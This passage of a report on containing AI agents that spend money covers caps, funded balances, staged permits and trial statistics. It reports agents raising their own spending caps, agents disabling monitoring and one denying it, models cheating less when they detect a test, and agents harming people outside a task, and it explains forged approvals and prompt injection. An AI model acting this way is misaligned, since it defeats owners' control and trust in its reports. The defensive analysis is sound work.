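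| Pre-trade check | Orders and payments that break a written rule | An order that fits the rules is usually a sensible one | Often not, if the agent misread the request or a seller deceived it | A detailed mandate, and human approval of unusual payments |
| Kill switch | What the agent does after someone stops it | It works slowly enough for someone to react | Rarely | Automatic triggers, and a plan for positions that remain open |
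| Position limit | One owner's total holding | Someone can link all its accounts | With a broker, usually; with anonymous wallets, no | A list of every account and sub-agent, counted together |
| Circuit breaker | The speed of a market-wide fall | Some traders will use the pause to change their minds | Unknown, especially if many agents share a model | A staggered restart and a variety of models |
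| Escrow | Loss to a seller who does not deliver | Someone can judge the work fairly | For simple conditions, yes; for quality, often not | An evaluator whom neither side controls |
| Staged permit | Harm while there is little evidence | It will behave in the next stage as it did in the last | Not after a model update, and perhaps not if it can recognise a test | New tests after each change, and checks that never stop completely |

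Some limits depend more than others on the agent's behaviour. With a funded balance, the money runs out whether the agent was mistaken, deceived or dishonest, so its behaviour hardly matters. A staged permit depends heavily on behaviour, because the regulator lets the agent do more based on what it has done so far.

### Enforced and requested limits

A limit is enforced if a party the agent cannot instruct applies it to every action. If a card has a $50 cap, the bank refuses a $60 payment. A limit is requested if the owner only asks the agent to respect it, for example by writing "never spend more than $50" in its instructions. If the agent tries to spend $60 anyway, the payment goes through.

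Limits that are only requested in an agent's instructions tend to be unreliable. *Agent Contracts* cites research in which language models often exceeded the computing budget in their instructions, especially when the budget was tight. It also compares eight popular frameworks for building agents. All of them could stop an agent after a set number of steps or a set time, but none had a built-in limit on spending. An owner who uses one of these frameworks has to add that limit or rely on the payment provider to cap spending.

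After 2010, the Market Access Rule moved stockbroking from requested to enforced limits. It ended a practice in which some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The SEC understood that some of these brokers relied only on customers' assurances that they had their own checks. The regulator calculated that a faulty algorithm with this access, sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

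In Uchibeke's replays, models made 140 payments to barred recipients when they decided alone and none when an outside program checked each transfer.

A budget blocks any purchase that would exceed it, whether useful or faulty, so an owner who sets it low will lose some useful work. In the experiments in *APEX* (2026), an external spending policy cut total spending by 27%, or $150, and stopped it at the set limit. But the policy blocked requests that would have exceeded the budget, so only 53% of requests succeeded.

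A limit is also no longer enforced if the agent can change it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, therefore requires a human to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions, with a biometric check for the most serious changes.

### An agent that makes mistakes

Mistakes are the easiest problem to contain, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to get round the limit. Funded balances, spending caps and pre-trade checks all work, provided they apply to running totals as well as single payments.

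Simple checks can prevent many of the agents' mistakes. Of the 960 payment runs in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, 175 failed. In 110 of those, the main fault was that the agent paid twice for something or paid more than the listed price. Software that compares each payment with past receipts and the seller's price list could block both errors. But 56 of the failed runs contained no payment or budget error. An agent can pay correctly and still give its client a wrong answer, which no limit on payments will catch. Each model attempted each task only once, so the counts are better evidence of which faults are common than of how often any one model fails.

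OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before the company's monitoring flags it. A kill switch is therefore useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but only a cap can stop a single large payment.

Staged permits suit this kind of agent well, because any frequent mistake will show up during a supervised stage. Escrow protects the owner if a seller fails to deliver, but not if the agent ordered the wrong thing. Position limits and circuit breakers rarely matter for one small account.

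### An agent steered by outsiders

An outsider who steers an agent, through prompt injection or a dishonest offer, can pick the most damaging payments that the limits allow. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 balance makes 20 payments of $50. If it sends one payment in 100 to the wrong place by mistake, the owner can expect to lose about $10. If an outsider gains control of it, the owner can lose the whole $1,000. The balance and the cap still hold, because the outsider can't change them at the bank either, but the owner should treat the maximum loss as a realistic possibility.

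An agent's record with honest sellers does not reliably predict how it will handle dishonest ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budgeting tasks but only seven of the 26 that centred on dishonest sellers. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same developer, passed two. A first month without attacks under a staged permit would not reveal these differences, so the supervised stage has to include deliberate attacks.

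A list of approved payees works well against outsiders who want the agent to send money to a new payee. Escrow works if the evaluator has no link to the seller. A kill switch depends on someone noticing the attack, and an attacker can act at night, when fewer people are likely to be watching.

Human approval protects the owner only if the owner sees the real payment details. An agent controlled by an outsider might describe a transfer to a stranger as an electricity bill. The bank or wallet should therefore show the payee and amount from the payment itself in the approval message, instead of the agent's summary.

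### An agent that pursues its task past a limit

An agent can break a limit without being attacked. If it is told to restock a shop by Friday, it may treat its spending cap as an obstacle. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap at least once, unprompted. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that two agents had weakened their monitoring and that one had then denied it. The company has no "satisfying explanation" for this.

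According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the persistence that helps long-running models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal use of one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests, closer monitoring and better controls for users. OpenAI was able to return the model to an earlier stage, but it found the failures only because it had already allowed internal use.

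Requested limits, including soft blocks (which a trader can dismiss), are weakest against this kind of agent. Past good behaviour also offers limited reassurance, because an owner whose agent has always kept to its cap may switch to a newer model that doesn't.

Enforced limits hold as long as the agent cannot reach the controls. Breckenridge and colleagues prove this mathematically for human approval. If everything the owner sees and sends passes through a computer that the agent controls, the agent can forge any approval the owner could give, and the service receiving it cannot tell the difference. The approval therefore has to come through something outside the agent's reach, such as a separate device, and the service must be able to verify that it came from that source.

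The team built a phone app that meets these conditions, provided nobody has tampered with the phone's operating system. The owner approves each action with a fingerprint or face scan, so they cannot let the agent give approval for convenience and later blame it for the result. The app cannot make the owner read the request before approving it.

An agent that keeps trying can also get past a check that is right only most of the time. If a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of forbidden requests, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A fixed program gives the same answer to the same request every time, which makes it safer than a second AI model as the final check. The system should also suspend the agent after a few refusals. OpenAI's guide likewise tells developers not to retry a blocked task automatically.

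### An agent that plans against its limits

An agent could also plan around its limits from the start. It might behave well during testing, split a purchase to stay below a threshold, or wait for a limit to reset. Trials with real money have produced little evidence of such sustained planning. Gemini 2.5 Flash evaded Nof1's rule against repeated holding, but that took a single step and did no harm. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

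A staged permit becomes unreliable if the agent can tell when it is being tested, because the 3/n rule assumes that past results are a fair sample of future ones. 300 clean payments under supervision would then be almost no evidence of how the agent would handle its first unsupervised payment. Random checks help because the agent cannot know which payments a person will review, but they have to continue for as long as the agent runs.

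A cap that resets limits a patient agent less than it seems to. A cap of $50 a day allows $18,250 a year, so the account balance matters more than the daily cap in a long trial.

Complicated rules give agents more ways to get round them. Under *AESP*, an agent can have several policies at once, and the software approves a payment that satisfies any one of them, so the loosest cap is the effective one. If an owner sets a $50 limit for daily purchases and a $500 limit for emergencies, a $200 payment for office snacks would go through under the emergency policy unless that policy also restricted what the agent could buy.

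A planning agent might also choose a lenient evaluator for escrow, or move a position to a market with no position limit, as Amaranth did. A kill switch stops the agent only if the owner can revoke every credential it holds, including any it acquired during the trial. A prepaid balance that only the owner can top up has none of these weaknesses, so it is the best protection against an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict.

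### Many agents acting together

Even if every agent stays within its own limit, the total loss can be far larger than anyone planned for. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents with $200 each, and each agent has a 1% chance per day of losing its whole balance. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day and the company loses about $2,000. If all the agents share a fault that wipes out their balances one day in 100, the company loses $200,000 that day and nothing on the other 99. The average daily loss is the same, but a $5,000 reserve would cover almost any day of independent failures and only a fortieth of the loss from the shared fault.

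Within one company, the remedy is to limit the total. *Agent Contracts* requires that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents add up to no more than its own, and found no violations in its tests. Running agents separately also doesn't guarantee that they will act independently. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

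Of the eight measures, only a circuit breaker acts on everyone at once, across companies. It relies on buyers returning during the pause, but if most traders ran on a few models, they might all reach the same decision and resume selling together. However, these traders might also follow the crowd less than people do.

Central banks are studying AI agents in financial markets. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) calls for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. *Project Logos*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The BIS launched the project in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The simulation could show which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

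### Debts and accounts that nobody checks

An enforced limit covers only the actions that pass through whoever enforces it. A bank can refuse a payment, but nobody has to approve a contract that an agent accepts from a supplier, so the bank's limit does not cover the resulting debt. An agent could take on such a debt by mistake, without trying to get round the limit. Of the eight measures, only a staged permit could limit this liability directly, by withholding the power to make contracts until a later stage.

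To enforce a limit on commitments, the owner has to put a person or program between the agent and its suppliers. The owner can withhold the tools for accepting terms and sending messages, or have someone approve each message before it goes out. If the agent has to negotiate alone, the owner can tell suppliers beforehand that it has no authority to commit more than, say, $200. A supplier that knew this would probably have a weaker claim to payment under a $4,800 contract. But a court would then have to enforce the limit, which is slower and more expensive than a bank refusing a payment.

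The law handles a similar problem in stockbroking by holding a broker responsible for all trading under its identifier, including its customers' trades, as the SEC notes, so the broker has good reason to refuse orders that a customer cannot afford. A supplier that takes orders from agents has less reason to check what they are allowed to agree to. Breeden counts liability for agents' mistaken or fraudulent transactions among the biggest open questions. If the law made suppliers bear part of the loss when they never checked an agent's mandate, more of them would probably check.

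Limits can also fail when nobody has linked the accounts they need to cover. Archegos's banks each set limits on their own dealings with the fund without seeing its positions elsewhere. AI agents could make this problem more common. As Gong points out, software can already trade from a cryptocurrency address without opening an account or passing an identity check, so an agent with suitable tools might use an address its owner doesn't know about.

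How much damage this does depends on the limit. A position limit or a list of approved payees fails at the new address, because nobody applies it there. A funded balance mostly still works, because any money the agent sends to the new address comes out of that balance.

Money from outside is an exception. If the agent sells $5,000 worth of goods and collects the payments at the new address, it can spend that $5,000 without any limit, and the owner may have to refund the customers. The owner should block transfers to unapproved addresses and control where customers' payments go.

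### The case that existing controls are enough

One view is that AI agents need very little beyond the financial controls that exist now. Banks and exchanges already expect some customers to steal, some traders to hide their losses and some software to malfunction. Fines and dismissal never stopped a determined fraudster. When anything did, it was more likely to be an empty account, a demand for collateral or the lack of a required second signature, and these limits also work on AI agents.

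The Market Access Rule supports the argument. The SEC wrote it to address computer faults, human errors and malicious acts, and a check that blocks an oversized order works whichever of these caused it. Seers (2026) reports that British authorities also insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough to deal with the risks of AI.

Agents are easier to control than people in some ways. An owner can record every payment an agent requests, test the same model a thousand times, and withdraw the agent's access without giving notice or facing an employment tribunal.

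The argument is largely right about enforced limits, and it explains why funded balances and outside payment checks carry over to agents with so few changes. It is weaker for controls that rely on ordinary employees, most of whom are neither perfectly honest nor determined to commit fraud. They respect a soft limit or report a mistake partly because they want to keep their jobs. *Agent Contracts* notes that penalties such as dismissal don't apply to most AI agents, which exist for a single task and then disappear.

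Penalties can still influence an agent's owner. Someone who has to pay the agent's debts has good reason to give it a small balance and few powers. But the threat of a fine or lawsuit restrains a company less if it has no assets beyond the funded balance, because it has much less to lose.

Existing controls also don't account for how fast agents act or how many can run at once. Unlike a bank's human traders, 1,000 copies of the same agent would all fall for the same trick within seconds. Breeden told European central bankers that Britain's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to oversee every action is unlikely to be realistic.

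Firms also sometimes apply existing controls badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a review of how brokers comply with the SEC's rule, lists unreasonable thresholds as a recurring problem. It also describes brokers that let an outside trading venue set their limits, and says limits should return to normal after a temporary change. If a firm raises a limit for one busy afternoon and never lowers it, human traders who rarely come near the limit may not notice for years, but an agent that keeps trying larger orders could discover it within minutes.

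## Planning a capped trial: how many tasks, and when to raise the limit

Before raising an agent's limits, an organiser needs to decide what evidence would justify doing so. Suppose a company that maintains office buildings wants an AI agent to buy its spare parts. It plans to let the agent spend up to $100 per task, then $1,000, then $10,000. Each task starts with one request from an employee and ends when someone has checked the goods. All the figures for this company are illustrative.

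### Limits for each stage

British law already makes trading firms plan this way. *Controlled deployment of algorithms* (2020), an article in the rules on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to set limits before it deploys an algorithm. These limits cover the number of instruments; the price, value and number of orders; the positions; and the number of trading venues. For a purchasing agent, the nearest equivalents are product types, payments, unpaid commitments and suppliers.

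| | $100 stage | $1,000 stage | $10,000 stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical purchase | $40 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Funded balance | $2,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Most payments per hour | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Suppliers | 10 approved | 30 approved | 30 approved, plus any that staff have vetted |
| Human approval | None | None | Every payment |
| The agent stops after | A serious failure, or three refused payments in a day | A serious failure, or two refused payments in a day | A serious failure, or one refused payment |
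| Who can stop it, and how fast | Any of three buyers, within four hours | The buyer on duty, within 30 minutes | The buyer who approves payments, before any money leaves |
| Records | Request, offers, tool calls, payment, delivery and model version | The same, plus all messages with suppliers | The same, plus what the buyer saw and decided |

The agent runs only in working hours and buys only parts. It pays in full and uses no credit or subscriptions. It handles about ten tasks a day at the $100 stage, five at the $1,000 stage and two at the $10,000 stage, so each balance covers five days of typical purchases.

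The loss formula for payments implies that a fault at the $1,000 stage could cost about $2,000 before the buyer on duty stops the agent. At the $10,000 stage, the first bad payment could cost the full $10,000, and only approval beforehand would prevent that loss. The formula would give just $2,500 for a 15-minute reaction time, because it counts a quarter of a payment when the agent can only make whole ones.

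Organisations often reduce supervision as they gain trust in an agent. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a progression from "shadow mode", in which the agent proposes and a person decides, to human approval of important actions, and then to autonomy within fixed permissions. The company starts with 50 tasks in shadow mode but brings back human approval when the sums become large.

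The cost of a buyer's time explains why. If a review takes ten minutes and costs $10, and one purchase in 100 loses its whole price, the average loss per purchase is $0.40 at the $100 stage, $4 at the $1,000 stage and $40 at the $10,000 stage. Reviewing every payment saves money only at the $10,000 stage, and only if the buyer catches more than a quarter of the bad purchases. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, likewise accepts more autonomy only with tighter controls on tools, budgets and records, though it presents this as a design rule rather than a measured result.

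### What counts as a failure

The company has to define serious failure before the trial, because staff may otherwise excuse an awkward case later. Its definition covers paying the wrong party, paying twice, buying unusable goods that the supplier won't take back, making a commitment without authority, and giving a supplier false information. It also covers any attempt to change the agent's limits by the agent itself. An attempt counts even if the bank blocks it, because the trial tests the agent as well as the bank's controls.

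Human approval can distort the count. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out that if a reviewer catches the bad cases, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer and not the agent. They know of no way to work out the agent's unsupervised failure rate from such a record alone. The company therefore excludes shadow-mode tasks and counts only those in which the agent paid without approval. The funded balance caps losses, so the company can afford to let the agent make mistakes and check every purchase afterwards.

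### How many tasks

The company wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks end in a serious failure. For that, it needs to run 299 tasks without one, which the 3/n rule approximates as 300.

If the company allows one failure, it needs the smallest n for which an agent with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of failing no more than once:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The smallest n is 473. Allowing a failure takes longer but makes the test less likely to reject a good agent:

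| Serious failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks | Chance of passing if it fails once in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| One | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| Two | 628 | 97% | 39% |

If the company allowed no failures, it would reject a very reliable agent about a quarter of the time, so it chooses 473 tasks and allows one failure. The US military standard *MIL-STD-690D* sets almost the same requirements for components. They must run for a total of 299,375 hours without a failure, or 474,375 hours with one, to show a failure rate of 1% per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence.

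Ten successful tasks would be far too few. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent could complete ten tasks without failing and still have a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

These calculations assume that one task's result does not affect another's. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that this assumption fails within an agent's run, because each step depends on what came before. Separate tasks can also be related if the agent keeps a memory or orders the same filter every week. If 299 clean tasks were made up of 30 groups of near-identical orders, and the orders in each group would succeed or fail together, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. The company should vary the products and suppliers, and count a repeated order only once.

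### The rule for moving up

The company writes its rule down before the first payment:

- The agent moves up after 473 unapproved tasks with no more than one serious failure.
- After the first serious failure, the agent stops until staff find the cause. If they change the agent, the count returns to zero.
- A second serious failure ends the stage, as does any attempt to change a limit or hide a payment.
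- The company can restart a stage once, and a manager outside the purchasing team must agree.
- The agent never gains the power to open credit accounts, sign contracts or change a supplier's bank details.

Without a written rule, testers might be tempted to aim for 299 clean tasks and switch to the 473-task test after one failure. Either test alone gives an agent with a 1% failure rate a 5% chance of passing, but switching raises that chance to about 7.6%.

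Restarting the count after every failure is worse, because even a poor agent would eventually pass if the company kept trying. An agent with a 1% failure rate would need about 1,900 tasks on average to complete 299 in a row without a failure. Allowing only one restart would still give that agent about a 10% chance of passing in one of its two attempts. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the company would have to require about 555 tasks per attempt instead of 473.

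Some actions should always require approval, however good the agent's record is, because they can't be undone. In Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of 33 types of action always need approval, including deleting a code repository and changing who has access to a system.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has stopped tests and set conditions for resuming them. In August 2026 it reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it made these changes before resuming most of the work around the start of October.

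### The worst case in money

A cap on each task allows large losses over hundreds of tasks. A single funded balance for the whole stage can reduce the maximum greatly:

| Stage | Largest direct loss with only a cap per task | Largest direct loss with one funded balance |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $47,300 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | $473,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | $4,730,000 | $40,000 |

The middle column assumes that the agent wastes the full amount on all 473 tasks. The lower figures hold only if staff refill the account by the exact price of purchases they have checked and never replace money the agent has lost. If refills are automatic, losses could reach the figures in the middle column. Losses could also exceed the lower figures if staff mistake a fraud for a good purchase. The agent may have to wait for a refill when deliveries are late.

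At the $100 stage, checking costs more than the agent could lose. At ten minutes and $10 each, 473 checks take about 79 hours and cost $4,730, more than twice the balance.

If the company later wanted to remove approval at the $10,000 stage, it would need evidence from 473 unapproved purchases. At $4,000 each, these would total about $1.9 million, and at two a day they would take 237 working days. Few companies buy enough parts to run that test, so most would do better to keep the approval step permanently.

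### Why success at one stage may not predict the next

A small sample will probably miss rare, large losses. Suppose one task in 1,000 at the $1,000 stage triggers a fault that empties the $10,000 balance. A trial of 473 tasks has a 62% chance of never triggering the fault. Yet the average loss from the fault is $10 per task, more than the $4 per task from losing a typical purchase once in 100 tasks.

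Engineers who assess nuclear safety use a related calculation called Wilks' formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) gives the same sample size of 299. With that many independent measurements, there is 95% confidence that the largest one is at least as high as 99% of all possible values. Applied to purchases, the formula does not limit losses in the worst 1% of cases, so the funded balance has to cap them.

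Larger sums also attract fraud. Suppose it costs a fraudster $200 to impersonate a supplier, and the trick works one time in 20. The fraudster can expect to take $5 per attempt with a $100 cap, $50 with a $1,000 cap, and $500 with a $10,000 cap, so the attack is profitable only at the highest cap. The agent could have a perfect record at the lower stages because nobody had tried to defraud it. Before raising the cap each time, the company should therefore test the agent with dishonest offers at the next stage's prices, using sellers the company controls so that it gets the money back.

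Bigger purchases also require new decisions. An agent can buy a $40 filter by picking a product and paying, but to buy a $4,000 pump it may have to compare quotes, negotiate delivery and check that the pump fits. If each step succeeds 99.8% of the time, a five-step purchase fails about 1% of the time and a 20-step purchase about 4%. *From Determinism to Delegation* gives the example of a less reliable agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and so would complete only 36% of 20-step tasks. The company could prepare by giving the agent some complicated purchases while the cap is still $100.

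A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one AISI test before its release, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The company can make its trial harder to recognise by using the same instructions and tools during the trial and afterwards.

The opposite mistake is also dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's security incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

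### When the model changes

The 473 tasks are evidence about one version of the agent. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the company can't simply add the two records together. EU trading firms, which have to retest their algorithms after material changes, must also date, approve and record each change, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. For a purchasing agent, a new tool or a rewritten instruction could matter as much as a new model.

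An update can change how well tests predict real behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of a Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this line and 7% of runs with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them tentative. Still, an organiser who had found that the line made little difference to Fable 5.1 could not have assumed the same of Fable 5.2.

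The company should use a fixed version of the model for as long as the developer offers it. It can run each new version on the saved requests in shadow mode, which puts no purchasing money at risk, and have a buyer examine every case where the old and new versions disagree. Saved requests don't test how the new version would deal with a live seller, so the company should also go back one stage and start a new count.

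Frequent model updates could make this rule unworkable. At five tasks a day, the $1,000 stage takes 95 working days (about 19 weeks), so the agent would never finish it if the developer retired each model after three months. The company could then accept a weaker standard, such as Taneja and Weber's 59 clean tasks, which take 12 days and put an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate. If 5% of tasks failed and each failure lost a typical $400 purchase, the average loss would be $20 per task. That is more than the $10 cost of a review, so the company should bring back approval at the $1,000 stage or return to the $100 cap.

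### More agents under the same cap

Total exposure can grow with the number of accounts, even if nobody raises a cap. If each of the 150,000 agentic accounts that Robinhood counted in September held $1,000, the combined exposure would be $150 million. With two million accounts of the same size, it would be $2 billion.

The purchasing company would face the same problem if it copied its agent to 20 branches after the $100 stage. With $10,000 each, the copies would have a total of $200,000, five times the balance planned for the $10,000 stage. They would handle 100 tasks a day, so even a 1% failure rate would mean about one serious failure a day. The rule for moving up should therefore treat extra copies as an increase in the limit. The company could make all 20 copies share one balance, with the bank keeping the running total.

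Running copies of an agent also produces evidence quickly, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Twenty copies could complete 473 tasks in five days, before a fault that depends on a month-end price change had time to appear. Agents that share a model also may not fail independently.

The more agents a company tests, the more are likely to pass by luck. If 100 agents each had a true failure rate of 1%, about five would pass a test at 95% confidence. Requiring 99% confidence would reduce that to about one, but each agent would have to complete 459 tasks without a failure.
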